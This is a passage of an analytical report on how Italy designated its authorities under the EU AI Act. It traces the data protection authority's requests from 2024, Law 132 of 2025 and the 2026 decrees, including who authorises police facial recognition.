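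Oddly, the Garante requested its inclusion among the Article 77 bodies only in an observation, even though its claim to that status was hard to dispute. Perhaps it thought a condition was unnecessary because the government could publish the list without waiting for Parliament.

### Who would authorise police facial recognition?

The Garante's reasoning on police use of real-time biometric identification differs from its formal conditions. Italy had to decide whether to allow the practice and, if so, which body would authorise each use under Article 5(3) of the AI Act.

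The Garante hoped the government would choose it for the authorising role. It cited its long experience with automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. It also pointed out that the police would have to notify it of each use anyway, so giving it the role would reduce paperwork.

Neither argument is very strong. Whoever authorises a police operation has to judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, and experience with automated decisions helps little with that. Criminal judges make similar judgements when they authorise wiretaps, and they are used to urgent requests. If the government had accepted all its requests, the Garante would also have had both to authorise the use of a facial recognition system and to supervise the same system under Article 74(8).

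The formal condition is worded more cautiously. It calls for rules on authorising these systems and for the law to indicate "the competent authority", but it does not name the Garante, so the government could satisfy it by choosing the courts.

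## What the 2025 law and the 2026 decree gave the Garante

The bill became law thirteen months after the Garante's August 2024 opinion, and AgID and ACN remained the chosen authorities throughout. The Senate approved it on 20 March 2025 and the Chamber of Deputies amended it on 25 June, according to the Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025). The Chamber voted 136 to 94, with 5 abstentions. The opposition Democratic Party voted against the bill, and the headline of its dossier, Partito Democratico's *DDL sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2025), was about money, workers' rights and the security of sensitive data. In September the Senate passed the final text by 77 votes to 55, with 2 abstentions, according to the press report *Intelligenza artificiale, sì alla legge. C'è un miliardo*.

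### The Commission's opinion and the Senate's changes

While the bill was before the Senate, the European Commission sent Italy a "detailed opinion" dated 4 November 2024. Governments must notify the Commission of certain draft rules on products and digital services, and the Commission issues a detailed opinion when it believes a draft may obstruct the single market. The government must then report how it intends to respond.

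The Commission raised the issue of the authorities' independence in the opinion that Rabitti and Bassan quote, which refers to the guarantees that data protection authorities have in policing, border control, justice and democratic processes. Parliament could have addressed this by naming the Garante for those areas or by protecting ACN's director from instructions and dismissal, but Article 20 of the final law does neither.

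The version of the bill that the Senate approved recognised three other independent bodies, the Bank of Italy, Consob and the insurance supervisor IVASS, as market surveillance authorities for AI in financial services. It also let their heads attend the coordination committee at the Prime Minister's office when the committee discussed matters that concerned them.

It is hard to find a reason in the AI Act for treating the Garante differently. States may depart from the Act's default for financial AI, but not from its independence conditions for police and border AI. The Senate wrote only the more flexible rule into the bill. Both rules apply from August 2026, so timing does not explain the difference either.

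### Stanzione's hearing of May 2025

In May 2025 Stanzione told two committees of the Chamber that the bill had not taken up the Garante's earlier remarks (*Audizione del Presidente del Garante per la protezione dei dati personali*). He treated the designation of AgID and ACN as settled and sought changes that would leave it in place. He did not ask for the whole role, a claim the Garante had at least recalled in its August opinion.

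He largely repeated the August 2024 requests on governance, including a seat on the committee and designation for the Article 74(8) areas. On the national AI strategy, he asked only that the government consult the Garante first, so that the strategy would not conflict with data protection law.

The Senate had excluded from the law certain police work against serious crime when it is done for national security. The AI Act also leaves national security to member states, so some exclusion was unavoidable. Stanzione did not oppose this one, but he also asked Parliament to specify that the special data protection regime for state security would apply to the police. The final Article 6 specifies the data protection rules for the intelligence services and ACN but does not mention the police.

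The Chamber voted the following month without making any of the governance changes he had requested.

### Articles 20 and 24 of Law 132

Parliament set out its choice of authorities in Article 20 of Law 132 of 23 September 2025, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, which the Gazzetta Ufficiale published two days later. The EU deadline for naming the authorities had passed on 2 August.

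Article 20 designates AgID and ACN as "national authorities for artificial intelligence" and keeps the bill's division of work, with AgID as notifying authority and ACN as market surveillance authority. ACN is also the single point of contact with the EU. When they run sandboxes, the agencies must consult the Defence Ministry and, on systems for the courts, the Justice Ministry, but they have no duty to consult the Garante on systems that use personal data.

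The coordination committee keeps the three members named in the bill, and the financial supervisors join them for matters within their own remit. A separate committee of ministers under Article 19 coordinates policy on publicly controlled or funded bodies that work on AI. It may invite AgID, ACN and "other interested parties", so the Garante could be invited but has no right to attend.

The savings clause, Article 20(4), preserves "the competences, tasks and powers" of the Garante, and those of the communications regulator AGCom as coordinator for digital services. If ACN found that a hiring tool complied with the AI Act, the Garante could still stop the tool's use of personal data under the GDPR, but it would have that power even without the clause. The clause does not entitle the Garante to be told about ACN's investigation or to comment before ACN decides.

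Parliament also did not expressly extend the clause to the law's own rules on personal data. For the thirty-day rule on health research, a separate provision, Article 8(6), preserves the Garante's powers to inspect, prohibit and penalise. This probably resolves the worry that the Garante's silence might count as approval, although Stanzione had wanted the law to state that these powers continue after the thirty days.

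Article 24 gave the government twelve months from the law's entry into force to adapt Italian law to the AI Act by legislative decree. The government had to obtain opinions from the parliamentary committees, the Garante and the Unified Conference, where the state meets the regions and local authorities. The decrees had to give the Article 20 authorities all the Act's powers to supervise, inspect and punish, "within the limits of the designation" in that article. They also had to include rules on police use of AI.

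Parliament gave no instruction on the Article 74(8) areas. Article 20 does not designate the Garante for anything, so the government needed another basis for giving it a role. The most likely basis is Article 24(2)(b), which requires whatever changes to existing law are necessary for "correct and complete" adaptation to the AI Act. Adaptation would have been incomplete if police AI had no qualified supervisor.

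### The draft decree on the authorities

The cabinet gave preliminary approval to two draft decrees on 10 June 2026. Government Act 421 covers the authorities' powers and the use of AI in education, work, health care and public offices, and Government Act 418 covers policing and liability. When the government sent Act 421 to the Senate on 3 July, it asked the committees to begin work urgently, although the opinions of the Garante, AgID, ACN and the Unified Conference had not arrived.

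According to the explanatory report in the Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), Article 5 gives ACN the general market surveillance role. The Bank of Italy supervises AI that banks use to judge creditworthiness, and IVASS supervises AI that insurers use to assess risk and set prices for life and health cover. Article 5 also names Consob, though none of the Act's current high-risk uses clearly falls to it.

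The Garante becomes the authority only for the high-risk systems in Article 74(8), such as software that helps officials examine asylum applications. Its remit also covers private companies, because these systems include some intended to influence how people vote.

It does not cover everything the police use. For systems below the high-risk threshold, which probably include ordinary translation software, the draft provides for cooperation between ACN and the Garante. ACN, the Prime Minister's agency, keeps the general role, so it would still supervise some of the AI in police stations.

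The draft partly provides the exchange of information that the Garante had sought since 2024. Article 7(5) requires AgID, ACN and the financial supervisors to arrange with the Garante to share relevant information promptly and completely "where necessary". This is firmer than the law's general duty to cooperate, but it leaves the details to the authorities and does not require ACN to ask for the Garante's opinion. Under Article 8, the Ministry of Enterprise convenes the bodies concerned when ACN and the regulators of particular products have a conflict of competence, but this procedure does not cover conflicts with the Garante.

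### The Garante's four conditions

On 14 July, the Garante adopted a favourable opinion on the draft decree, no. 532 (*Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna*, 2026). It considered the draft broadly consistent with the AI Act and Law 132, but attached four conditions concerning the practical powers and duties that come with the new role.

The first was the power to issue guidelines, recommendations and good practices, which Article 11 gave to the "national authorities for artificial intelligence" and the financial supervisors. The draft reserved the title of national authority for AgID and ACN and classed the Garante only as a market surveillance authority. The Garante could therefore have penalised a police force for misusing a system, but it had no express power under the decree to publish guidance on proper use.

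The second condition concerned fines. The draft let the other independent authorities follow their own sectoral procedures, and the Garante wanted to follow its own, under Article 166 of the Privacy Code. It also asked to apply the rule that returns half of the proceeds from its fines to its own budget.

The third condition followed from the Garante's duty to act as a notified body, assessing certain biometric systems before the police or immigration authorities use them. The AI Act requires notified bodies to take out liability insurance unless the state accepts liability or is directly responsible for the assessment. The Garante asked the government to specify which arrangement would apply, which would settle who would pay if it wrongly approved a system, such as one for facial recognition, and somebody was harmed.

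The fourth concerned sandboxes. Article 26 of the draft put AgID and ACN in charge and did not provide for the Garante's participation when a project used personal data. The Garante correctly called this contrary to Article 57(10) of the AI Act, and it had raised the subject in both 2024 and 2025. Another article allowed "other competent administrations" to join the sandbox's operational group but did not require it. The EU rule binds Italy directly, so the agencies would have had to involve the Garante even if the decree did not mention it.

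The draft prohibited fully automated decisions on hiring, contract changes and dismissal. In its opinion, the Garante also suggested extending this ban to evaluations of workers that could significantly affect their jobs.

### More work without more money

Stanzione explained the conditions to the same two Chamber committees in July 2026. In *Audizione del Presidente del Garante per la protezione dei dati personali*, he said the general role "would have had" important benefits for simplification, but he was no longer asking for it. He still said that Article 74(8) obliged Italy to appoint the Garante, and he did not mention the alternative.

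Stanzione's strongest complaint was about resources. Article 51 of the draft ruled out new public spending, as Law 132 required. He warned that this could seriously weaken the whole system of supervision. He described a "dramatic" and growing mismatch between the Garante's duties and its staff, which he said was very small even compared with those of its counterparts in other member states. He gave no figures. The written opinion also called the Garante's funding insufficient but did not make an increase one of the four conditions.

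The ban applied to every authority, but they had different resources to begin with. The government's *Relazione tecnica* (2026), on a 53-article version of the draft, justified ACN's new duties partly by the steady growth in the agency's budget and specialised staff since 2021. ACN's authorised workforce could reach 669 during 2026, but the agency has many duties besides AI, so this figure does not measure its capacity for AI work.

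The complaint also weakens the Garante's 2024 claim to be the quicker and cheaper choice for the whole role, because Stanzione now doubted that the authority had enough staff for a limited part of that role. The Garante could reasonably reply that it had never offered to do the work without more money, but the government would have had to provide that money if it had accepted the March 2024 request.

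### Who authorises live facial recognition

The government chose prosecutors and judges to authorise police use of real-time biometric identification. The consultancy noze, in *Italian AI Act decrees* (2026), reports that the public prosecutor authorises it for crime prevention. The police must submit a reasoned request covering a defined area. The authorisation lasts at most fifteen days, but the prosecutor can renew it. In criminal investigations, the judge for preliminary investigations decides.

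This met the Garante's formal condition of August 2024 but disappointed its hope of deciding itself.

Under Article 5(3) of the AI Act, the judge is a safer choice than the prosecutor, whose role is more open to dispute even though Italian prosecutors belong to the judiciary and do not take orders from the government. In 2021 the EU Court of Justice ruled in an Estonian case about telephone data (C-746/18) that a prosecutor who directs an investigation, and may later bring the charges, is not independent enough to authorise access to the data. That case concerned a different law, and in preventive work there may be no investigation to direct, but the ruling still supports those in the governing majority who, according to noze, wanted a judge to decide.

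The Garante had more success as an adviser on Act 418. In opinion no. 531, also of 14 July, it objected to video surveillance that would automatically process the face of everyone at a venue. It considered this inconsistent with the AI Act, which permits targeted searches for suspects or convicted people. noze links the objection to a change in the final version. That version lets cameras record, but facial recognition starts only after a confirmed offence, and the police must delete the images after seven days unless an investigation is open.

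### Final approval in August 2026

The cabinet gave both decrees final approval on 4 August 2026, eight weeks after the preliminary vote. According to noze, they had not yet appeared in the Official Gazette the next day. The account of Act 421 here, including the last column of the table, is therefore based on the draft, and the final wording may differ. The entry on police biometrics is based on noze's description of the approved decree.

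| The Garante's request in August 2024 | Law 132 of 2025 | The 2026 decrees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A part in the national AI strategy | None; AgID and ACN must agree to the strategy | No change |
| A seat on the coordination committee | None; financial supervisors attend for their own business | Savings clause for the Garante's powers, but no sign of a seat |
| Exchange of information and consultation on individual cases | General duty to cooperate | Arrangements for sharing information; no duty to seek its opinion |
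| Savings clause covering the law's own data rules | General clause only, plus a specific one for health research | General clause repeated for the committee |
| Designation for the Article 74(8) areas | None | Granted for high-risk systems |
| Involvement in sandboxes | None | Absent from the draft; fourth condition of July 2026 |
| Rules and a named authority for police biometric identification | General mandate to regulate police AI | Public prosecutor or judge |
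| Inclusion among the Article 77 bodies | No list | Coordination with those bodies, but no list |

According to the government's press release, reproduced in *Consiglio dei Ministri n. 185 del 4 agosto 2026* (2026) by the builders' association ANCE, the final decree spells out the Garante's powers over AI used in law enforcement, migration and asylum, and border control. The draft had detailed ACN's powers of inspection and correction, so this seems to fill a real gap in the Garante's role. It may also satisfy the conditions on guidelines and fines, but the press release does not say what the powers are. The press release mentions no other change to the Garante's role, and it does not mention liability for biometric assessments or the Garante's participation in sandboxes.

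The press release also omits justice and democratic processes, which the draft had included. This may just be loose summarising. noze still listed all four fields under the Garante the following day, before the text was available. If the government did remove justice and democratic processes, it would have needed another equally independent authority for them, and ACN did not qualify.
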